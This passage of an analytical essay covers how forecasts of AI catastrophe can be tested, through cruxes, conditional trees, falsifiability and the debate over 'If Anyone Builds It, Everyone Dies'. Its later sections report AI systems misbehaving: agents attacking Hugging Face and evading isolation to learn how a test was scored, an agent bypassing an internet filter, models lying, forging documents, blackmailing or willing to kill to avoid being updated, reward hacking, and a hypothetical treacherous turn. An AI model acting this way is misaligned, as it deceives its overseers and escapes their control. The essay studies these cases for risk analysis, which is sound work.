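Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3. The institute should measure a correlation of about 0.21 if half of the variation in scores comes from skill, but only about 0.09 if a tenth does. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would probably detect the relationship in the first case and miss it in the second. Several of the questions also depended on the same events, which leaves even less independent information about each person's skill.

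The tournament's report also found that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly closely in their forecasts of 45 shorter-range indicators. When people who disagree about 2100 give the same forecasts for 2025, the events of 2025 can't show which of them is right, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help much.

Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record outside the tournament, also disagreed with its superforecasters. It gave a 25% chance that AI would take over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe of any kind happened before sufficiently advanced AI existed. A takeover need not kill 10% of humanity, so this isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's estimate came from only 13 people, who may have known more about the technology than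 the superforecasters did.

Answers to a survey after the tournament suggest that correcting the superforecasters' errors on AI progress would leave most of their disagreement with the AI experts about extinction in place. The superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. When they assumed that it would, their median for extinction by 2100 was still only 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The question was loosely worded, but the experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times afterwards. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens once such systems exist, and no question that had resolved by 2025 tested that.

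A longer record would help, but it takes a long time to build. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within two years. *Long range subjective probability* used forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Those forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, which is hardly any evidence.

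## Finding earlier events that should change the estimate

A forecaster can find out well before 2100 whether her estimate for 2100 needs changing. She can name an event that might happen by 2030 and write down three numbers in advance: the probability of the event, her estimate for 2100 if it happens, and her estimate if it doesn't. Forecasters call such an event a crux. In 2030, others can see which estimate applies and ask whether she has adopted it.

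The three numbers have to fit her present estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, gives the crux a 30% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 34% if it happened. The futures in which the crux happens contribute 0.34 × 0.30, or 10.2 percentage points, to the 20%. The other 9.8 points must come from the futures in which it doesn't happen. These have a probability of 70%, so her estimate in them must be 9.8/0.70, or 14%.

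People can easily focus on what would be alarming and forget what its absence would mean. If she planned to raise her estimate to 34% if the event happened but keep it at 20% otherwise, her average future estimate would be 24.2%. She should therefore already believe 24.2% and would have no reason to wait for 2030.

### Ranking possible cruxes

A useful crux has a real chance of happening and would make a real difference. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, combine the two in a measure called the value of information. It is the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score for the catastrophe once she knows how the crux turned out:

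value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D(p, q) is the improvement she expects from reporting p instead of q when she now believes p. In the example, D is 0.053 if the crux happens and 0.012 if it doesn't, which gives a value of about 0.025. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum. The table compares the crux with three other events for the same forecaster.

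| Event | Probability | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux in the example | 30% | 34% | 14% | 4.9% |
| Dramatic but nearly impossible | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly certain | 99% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0.07% |
| Unrelated to the catastrophe | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

If the dramatic event happened, it would change her estimate by 70 points, but she will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen, as she expected. Such events can still be worth listing as warning signs, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "red flags" and report separately.

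Two people who disagree can also look for a crux, a question whose answer should bring them closer together. The value of discrimination measures how much less they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer, and is negative if they would disagree more. The likelihood ratio is a simpler measure. If a worried person gives an event a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, its occurrence favours the worried person's view of the near future by 25 to 1. An event to which both give the same probability favours neither view.

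### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in April and May 2023, in the adversarial collaboration that followed its tournament. In such a collaboration, opponents try to agree beforehand on the evidence that should change each side's view. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, whom it found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general.

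At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Outside events were partly responsible for this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

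Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then tried to find cruxes. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, from which the organisers wrote 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely the catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then used the constraint above to calculate how likely the catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

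These are the groups' median answers for six of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't have to satisfy the constraint.

| Event by 2030 | Probability (worried) | Probability (sceptics) | Worried estimate if yes / if no | Sceptical estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
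| The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
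| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each group's top crux was whether people who think like its own members would change their minds. The question about safety researchers was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the median worried participant and nothing to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expect the people they trust to change their minds only in response to strong new evidence, and doubt that participants would simply follow their peers. That is reasonable, but these cruxes don't identify what the evidence would be.

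Otherwise the groups' five highest-ranked cruxes didn't overlap. Sceptics cared about lethal technology, AI interference in an election and attempts to shut down a system that sought power. Worried participants cared about war, the evaluators' findings and whether anyone would find a convincing solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some popular topics, including economic growth and a law requiring tests before an AI system's release, had no value for the median person in either group. A question can also fail because of its wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce, and another objected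 that everything depended on who judged them.

### How much of the gap a crux would close

The question about evaluators was the best crux for reducing disagreement. It covers ARC Evals (now called METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, using the aliases Blake for a sceptic and Yael for someone who was worried.

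| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because she would become much more worried and he would hardly move. They are more likely to converge if evaluators don't find them, because she would become less worried. To average the two cases, the institute combined the pair's probabilities of "yes" into a single figure of 22% and calculated that the gap would shrink by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. Its measure of disagreement uses logarithms. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%.

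Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because the risk from that possibility alone would exceed 0.1%. More generally, no likely event can raise a very low estimate by much if the person holding it is consistent.

Scores were higher when the organisers used each person's own best crux. The median was 5.3% of the maximum for the worried group and 9.5% for the sceptics. For a worried participant at 25%, a score of 5.3% is like having a crux with a 20% chance of happening that would lower the estimate to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it didn't. But some of these scores will be high by luck, because each is the person's highest from up to 37 mostly hurried answers.

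The institute didn't ask how participants would react if several cruxes happened together. The 5% figure is for the best single question, so the whole set could close more of the gap. Five cruxes might change a sceptic's estimate a lot if they were unrelated, but little more than one would if they all resulted from the same breakthrough.

### Disagreements that last beyond 2030

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group gave a median probability of 88%, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

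| When the first such outcome happens | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement on this broader question is about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to use powerful systems widely. A crux that resolves in 2030 is a weak test of an expectation about 2450. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also asked whether the question about replacing humans covered people who relied on AI advisers that served them well, or who gradually turned into AI themselves, so participants may have been giving dates for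 different futures.

The two groups' totals were similar, but they also disagreed about severity. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, which is 600 times as high. For a large fall in well-being because people misused AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason rather than about AI. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while worried participants did the same with everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Because the lists are long, the first method gives a low probability of extinction and the second a low probability of survival. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while worried participants thought that past cases were a poor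 guide to something so new. The institute has suggested studying whether people who trust many-step arguments forecast more or less accurately on other subjects. This could test their general outlook, which questions about AI in 2030 cannot do.

People may even disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate. The institute asked what participants would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Even the group already worried about AI split six to five. Unless people record their interpretation beforehand, both sides could claim afterwards that the growth had proved them right.

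### Conditional trees

In another study, the institute tried to show how one event leads to another, which a list of separate cruxes doesn't do. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities described earlier, from forecasting questions whose value they could measure.

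A small invented tree shows the idea. An expert gives a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2045 companies will regularly lose control of such systems for months, and otherwise a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 15% if they do lose control in this way and 1% if they don't. Her estimate is therefore

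- 8% if the copying happens by 2030
- 2.4% if it doesn't
- about 3.5% today.

Someone else can keep this structure and use their own numbers. If they think companies have a 10% chance of regularly losing control whether or not the copying happens, the 2030 event has no value as a crux for them, and the tree shows where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this kind of exchange because correcting somebody else's model is much easier than building one from nothing. It notes that the adversarial collaboration instead asked everyone many conditional questions about the same final outcome and compared which conditions mattered to each person.

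In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute invited the public to forecast whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, as well as the four earlier indicators that the study found most informative. Visitors can also combine each indicator with the population question in a conditional pair, estimating the risk of the catastrophe first assuming the indicator happens and then assuming it doesn't. Only one of those two forecasts will ever apply, so the other can't be checked against outcomes.

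### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by using software themselves) did several things that resemble events in the 2023 questions. From 11 to 13 July, some agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to a swarm of its own agents and then moved to contain them (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

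The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

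This was very close to what the worried participants feared, and METR was the organisation named in the best crux. But the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do three things.

| Required finding | What the reports describe |
|---|---|
| AI can devise effective strategies for replicating itself | Agents communicating and breaking in, but not copying themselves |
| AI can effectively acquire resources | Access to another company's systems, which might count |
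| AI can successfully evade deactivation "in the wild" | OpenAI containing the agents, with no successful escape from shutdown |

On this evidence the answer is still "no", and the question stays open until the end of 2030. The deactivation requirement could also decide a future case either way, because evaluators use their own standards to decide what is effective. An agent that starts a new copy on a rented server whenever someone switches off the old one has evaded deactivation in a weak sense. It would be much harder to break into a secure data centre with enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, and stay there.

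The question about shutting down a system that seeks power resolves as "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it shows one of several kinds of behaviour. These include hacking autonomously and trying to get around the developers' attempts to restrict it. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, and OpenAI tried to stop them. A judge would have to decide whether the hacking was autonomous, given that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test. The judge would also have to decide whether "system" means the running agents or the model behind them, because stopping the agents disables them but leaves the model intact.

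A later incident fits the wording better. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter restricting its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, shutting down the process that was running the agent. A judge could therefore reasonably answer "yes", although the harm was trivial compared with an attack on a company.

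A "yes" would favour the worried group's view of the near future by 6 to 1, because its median forecast in 2023 was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. But it would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe only to 0.20%. A sceptic could therefore be badly surprised by the incidents and still have good reason, based on their own earlier forecasts, to think extinction very unlikely.

Two other questions show how much the answer depends on the threshold. One was whether AI would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days, and nothing reported about these incidents comes near that. The other required a significant example of a leading model seeking power by deceiving human experts over a sustained period. The agents' message board might count if they hid it deliberately, but perhaps not if it went unnoticed only because nobody was looking.

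### A crux about nuclear war

The same method works for other dangers. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. She considers using "a nuclear attack by 2035" as her crux, and gives it a 6% chance. Before settling on a single estimate, she divides that possibility in two.

| By the end of 2035 | Probability | Her estimate for 2100 |
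|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack and a nuclear reply | 2% | 20% |
| A nuclear attack without a nuclear reply | 4% | 5% |
| No nuclear attack | 94% | 4.7% |

An attack without a reply would show that leaders were willing to use the weapons, but also that a country could suffer an attack without escalating. She thinks these lessons would roughly cancel out. If she had used the single crux, she would have recorded 10%, the average for the first two rows, and then doubled her estimate after an attack that should leave it roughly unchanged.

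### How cruxes stop working

A crux can become less informative when people have a reason to influence its result. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the leading AI models could escape their developers' control. The evaluators' tests have a 60% chance of revealing this ability if it exists, and they never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower her estimate to about 12%. Now suppose a government announces that it will ban any model that fails. Developers start training their models to do well on these particular tests, and the chance that the tests reveal a dangerous model falls to 20%. A clean result should now lower her estimate only to about 21%, so if she still assumed a 60% chance of detection, her new estimate would be much too low.

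A crux can also resolve as "yes" without any increase in danger. The list of power-seeking behaviour includes opening a cryptocurrency wallet without permission, so a harmless experiment that a developer then switched off might count. One sceptic raised a similar objection to the question about evaluators, arguing that the three abilities might exist "only barely", that the question didn't require anyone to come to harm, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Some worried participants agreed with part of this, and would have been reassured to learn that evaluators could catch such abilities by 2030.

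People may also react differently from how they predicted. The worried participants generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI, one from 60% to 30%. Their conditional forecasts could be unstable even before any of the events occurred. The institute asked the worried group how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two increasingly harmful disasters. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's. In the longer exercise, individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

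Some of this disagreement comes from people imagining different events when they read the same words. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system that defeats a government, while a sceptic pictures a program that ignores a command. They might give very different answers even if they would react the same way to the same event. Forecasters can reduce this problem by writing down estimates for a mild example and a severe one. For example, a forecaster could have written in 2023 what her estimate would be after an agent slipped past an internet filter, and after hundreds of agents attacked a company together. She could then have compared those estimates with her reaction to each of the 2026 incidents.

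## Testing a theory that predicts only the final outcome

Looking for cruxes doesn't help if a theory of catastrophe predicts nothing about the years before the catastrophe. Critics say the best-known argument that AI will kill everyone has this problem, and call it unfalsifiable.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory counts as scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it. "There is a white raven somewhere" is not, because however many black ravens people find, the white one could be somewhere else. Popper wanted to separate science from other subjects, and he didn't think that every unfalsifiable statement was false or meaningless.

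No single outcome can strictly contradict a probability. If a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, both survival and extinction are consistent with her forecast. Even if she gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 10% chance and none of them happens, her forecasts could still be right, although the chance of that result would then be only about 1 in 38,000. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. This rule could refute the hundred forecasts taken together, but it can't refute the single forecast about extinction, because neither survival nor extinction would be improbable enough.

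People who call a claim unfalsifiable often run together three different complaints:

- **No observation could ever bear on it.** An example is the claim that AI secretly controls every government and has removed all possible evidence of this.
- **Nobody can check it in time.** The claim about the number of people alive in 2100 has this problem, although it is falsifiable in Popper's sense.
- **It is false.** "No computer will ever beat the world chess champion" was perfectly falsifiable, and a computer refuted it in 1997.

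A claim that nobody can check in time may still be true. If being uncheckable in time counted against the claim that AI will cause extinction by 2100, it would count equally against the claim that AI won't, and one of the two must be true. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who is very confident in either claim what their confidence is based on.

### The case for doom and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) using anything like current methods. The literal claim is falsifiable, because somebody could build such a system and people could go on living. But readers want to know whether the claim is true before anyone tries.

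Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train an AI system to behave well but can't choose the motives that produce the behaviour. They compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. An AI system trained to be helpful might similarly have strange motives that lead to helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. Once it was powerful enough, it would act on those motives, and everyone would die as a side effect.

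They don't claim to know when or how this will happen. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, they say it is very difficult to predict dates, or who will do what in which order, but they think some other facts about the future are much easier to predict. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can follow its molecules. The book's online supplement adds, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, that an ordinary player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can easily predict that it will win.

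Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They run the AI company Mechanize and write that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

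The book's supplement does offer evidence from earlier systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current AI is helpful to most users most of the time. To tell an AI system that really wants to help from one with stranger drives, they look at how AI behaves in unusual situations, and list six cases:

1. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Its developer, Anthropic, reported that such extreme behaviour was rare in the final version, though more common than in earlier models.
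2. In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person, or at least acted as if they were, to avoid being updated.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to notice.
4. The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
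6. Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and in some cases psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that it contrasts sharply with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Barnett and colleagues think the list instead supports a "human drives" theory, because they consider all six kinds of behaviour distinctly human. They point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day but rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

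Yudkowsky and Soares regard ordinary good behaviour as weak evidence, because developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but they say an intent to poison people is an implausible one without specific evidence of a plot.

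The comparison has merit, but we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such experience of AI systems powerful enough to get away with harming people. If a chatbot is 99% likely to give a friendly answer whether its motives are good or strange, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about its motives.

### Predicting the end without the path

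Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its path. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in any given minute. Nobody can predict whether it will decay in the first minute, but its chance of surviving an hour is about one in a billion billion.

However, we can be this confident only because physicists have measured the half-life. Suppose they hadn't, and the half-life was equally likely to be one minute or a thousand years. The chance of decay within an hour would then be about 50%. So we still need evidence about the process to be confident about the final outcome.

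The chess example also relies on things we already know. Stockfish has beaten strong players many times, its opponent wants the opposite result, and the rules define winning. A superintelligence might be equally good at getting what it wants, but we would also need to know that it wanted something incompatible with human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares think its goals are practically impossible to predict in detail, but they argue that most of the goals that could produce friendly behaviour today would have terrible results if a superintelligence pursued them.

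This is like expecting a lottery ticket to lose because most tickets do, except that training doesn't pick goals at random. segyges objects in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the autocorrect on a phone. If autocorrect chose at random from 50,000 words, it would be right about once in 50,000 attempts, but programmers designed it to favour likely words. So we need to know how strongly training favours the goals developers intend, and experiments on existing systems can provide some evidence.

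A good theory that predicts a final outcome usually also implies something about what happens along the way. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid should appear in the sky next month. If it appears somewhere else, the impact becomes less likely. Similarly, if Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces alien drives, they should be able to describe an experimental result that would surprise them, though they don't have to predict details such as which company will lead the field in 2028.

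### Rivals who agree until the end

Suppose three engineers are watching a river rise behind a dam. Anna and Ben both expect the water to reach the top on Saturday. Anna thinks the dam will then break, and Ben thinks it will hold. Carla expects the river to start falling on Wednesday. If the water is still rising on Thursday, Carla was wrong, but the measurements can't help us choose between Anna and Ben.

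If two theories predict the same events up to a certain date, nothing that happens before then can favour either. Ben might complain that Anna's theory makes no predictions before Saturday that could distinguish it from his, but the complaint applies equally to his own theory. Similarly, someone who expects very powerful AI and extinction has made many risky predictions that people who think powerful AI is impossible would reject. But perhaps none of their predictions about events before the final outcome would be rejected by people who expect equally powerful AI and a good outcome.

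This symmetry applies to pairs of theories and doesn't make every theory equally falsifiable in Popper's sense. Anna and Ben will both find out on Saturday whether they were right, but no result could contradict a fourth engineer who says that the dam may or may not break. Barnett and colleagues suspect Yudkowsky and Soares of something similar. They say that the two failed to predict how easy it would be to make today's language models friendly, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for this.

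The idea that weak AI might behave well and strong AI badly is older than these models, so it isn't just an excuse people invented after ChatGPT appeared. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. But anyone who expects AI to hide its motives until it is strong can't also count open misbehaviour by today's weak systems as a successful prediction without explaining which bad behaviour AI would hide and which it would show.

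Anna and Ben may also disagree about what will happen before Saturday. If Anna expects the dam to break because its concrete is cracked, and Ben thinks the concrete is sound, then she should expect leaks beforehand and he shouldn't. Asking why they expect different outcomes can reveal an earlier test that neither had mentioned.

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about engineering, and their disagreement may allow a test of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that people can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that could. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the problem with a spacecraft landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they didn't anticipate those conditions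 perfectly. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which it might, like Microsoft, be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. People could then find and correct problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Both sides could therefore predict how often a safety method developed on one generation of AI will still work on the next, more capable one. Barnett and colleagues should predict a higher rate than Yudkowsky and Soares. The test would be imperfect, because every system tested would still be too weak to kill everyone, but it would address the disagreement more directly than counting friendly conversations.

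### The same evidence against different rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory of alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory of human drives. The same six cases can be strong evidence in the first comparison and no evidence in the second.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers another rival view. It argues that current AI is probably not so alien, because it learns human concepts from human writing, and that alien motives need not be fatal anyway. They would be dangerous in AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals as hard as possible. Developers could try to build systems that follow instructions safely instead, which would leave much more room for error.

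Suppose a reader gives each of these four theories a 25% chance of being right. She then learns that, in an experiment designed to provoke blackmail, a leading model used it to avoid being replaced. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Theory | Chance of blackmail if the theory is right | Her belief before | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has alien drives that will prove fatal | 60% | 25% | 32% |
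| AI has alien drives, but people can use it safely | 60% | 25% | 32% |
| AI has human drives | 60% | 25% | 32% |
| It is easy to make AI nice | 5% | 25% | 3% |

The blackmail favours the theory of fatal alien drives by 12 to 1 over the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, but doesn't favour it over the other two theories. The reader becomes slightly more worried, but more evidence of exactly this kind could never raise her belief in the fatal theory above one third, because it would support the other two theories equally.

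To tell alien drives from human ones, the reader needs behaviour that would be strange in a person. The book's supplement has better examples than the six cases. Two language models left to talk to each other can drift into bizarre gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. Few humans would do this, so it is some evidence for alien drives, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether those drives will be fatal.

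If the blackmail counts in favour of alien drives, its absence must count against them. With the figures in the table, a model that didn't blackmail anyone would be evidence, by 95 to 40 or about 2.4 to 1, for the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Anyone who treats both results as support for the same theory over the same rival has made an arithmetic mistake.

A human-drives theory isn't necessarily reassuring, either. In a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because he would probably have selfish preferences that other people didn't share. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept humans with greatly enhanced intelligence should accept equally intelligent AI with similar morals, but this argument persuades only people who would trust such humans with so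 much power.

Another reader objected that logical arguments also count, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AI. This is a good reason not to dismiss a theory just because today's systems seem safe. But in that case today's systems can't confirm the theory either, and the case for it depends entirely on the quality of the argument. Replying in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter called S.K. makes the related point that AI may not attempt a takeover unless it knows that it could succeed.

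The agent attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that making AI nice is easy. But the agents' apparent aim, learning how their test was scored, resembles reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), which Barnett and colleagues had already listed as a plausible risk. The attack is therefore much weaker evidence against their view than against the view that AI is already safe.

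### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, took the opposite approach. It describes what AI would be able to do, and how companies and governments would respond, in successive periods from 2025 onwards. Because the predictions had dates, the group could grade those for 2025 in February 2026 and publish an update in July, long before the events at the end of the scenario.

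We can grade a numerical prediction by comparing actual progress with predicted progress. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI's score on a test will rise from 40% to 80% in a year, but it reaches only 70%. AI has made 30 points of progress instead of 40, which is 75% of the predicted pace. If everything else continued at that pace, an event predicted for two years after the start would come eight months late. Predictions about how people will react are harder to grade, and authors who grade their own predictions may be generous about what they meant.

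One wrong detail is not a fair reason to reject such a scenario. If a scenario contains twenty independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all twenty will is only about 1%. Readers should expect around four misses and grade the predictions one by one.

But even if *AI 2027* predicted the pace of AI progress perfectly, that wouldn't confirm either of its two endings. They branch off in the autumn of 2027, after a company finds signs that its best AI system is working against it. In one ending, the company continues and AI kills humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds AI that people can control, and humanity survives. Both endings follow from the same earlier events, so predicting those events accurately wouldn't be evidence for one ending over the other.

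The pace of AI progress can still affect how worried somebody should be. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be as fast as in the scenario. She puts the risk of extinction at 30% if it is and 2% if it isn't, which makes 7.6% overall. If progress turns out to be that fast, her estimate should rise to 30%. Her friend thinks the risk is 1% at any speed, so his estimate should stay at 1%. Neither of them would have learned whether 30% or 1% was the better estimate for a world with fast progress.

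Slow progress wouldn't refute the ending either, since the same events could happen later. Anyone who proposes a scenario would have to say in advance how slow progress must be, or what else must happen, for them to abandon the ending instead of postponing it.

### Putting the sceptic to the test

People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity also have a theory about the future, even if they have never written it down. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask them to say how humanity survives. The paper's argument for doom has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two main ways, which gives four survival stories. The last column of the table adds examples of results that should lower confidence in each story.

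| How humanity survives | A difficulty that Cappelen and colleagues raise | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | AI may speed up research on AI | AI completes year-long research projects without help |
| Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing while others stop | A deadly accident clearly caused by AI leads to no lasting ban |
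| AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control | More capable models seek control more often, despite training against it |
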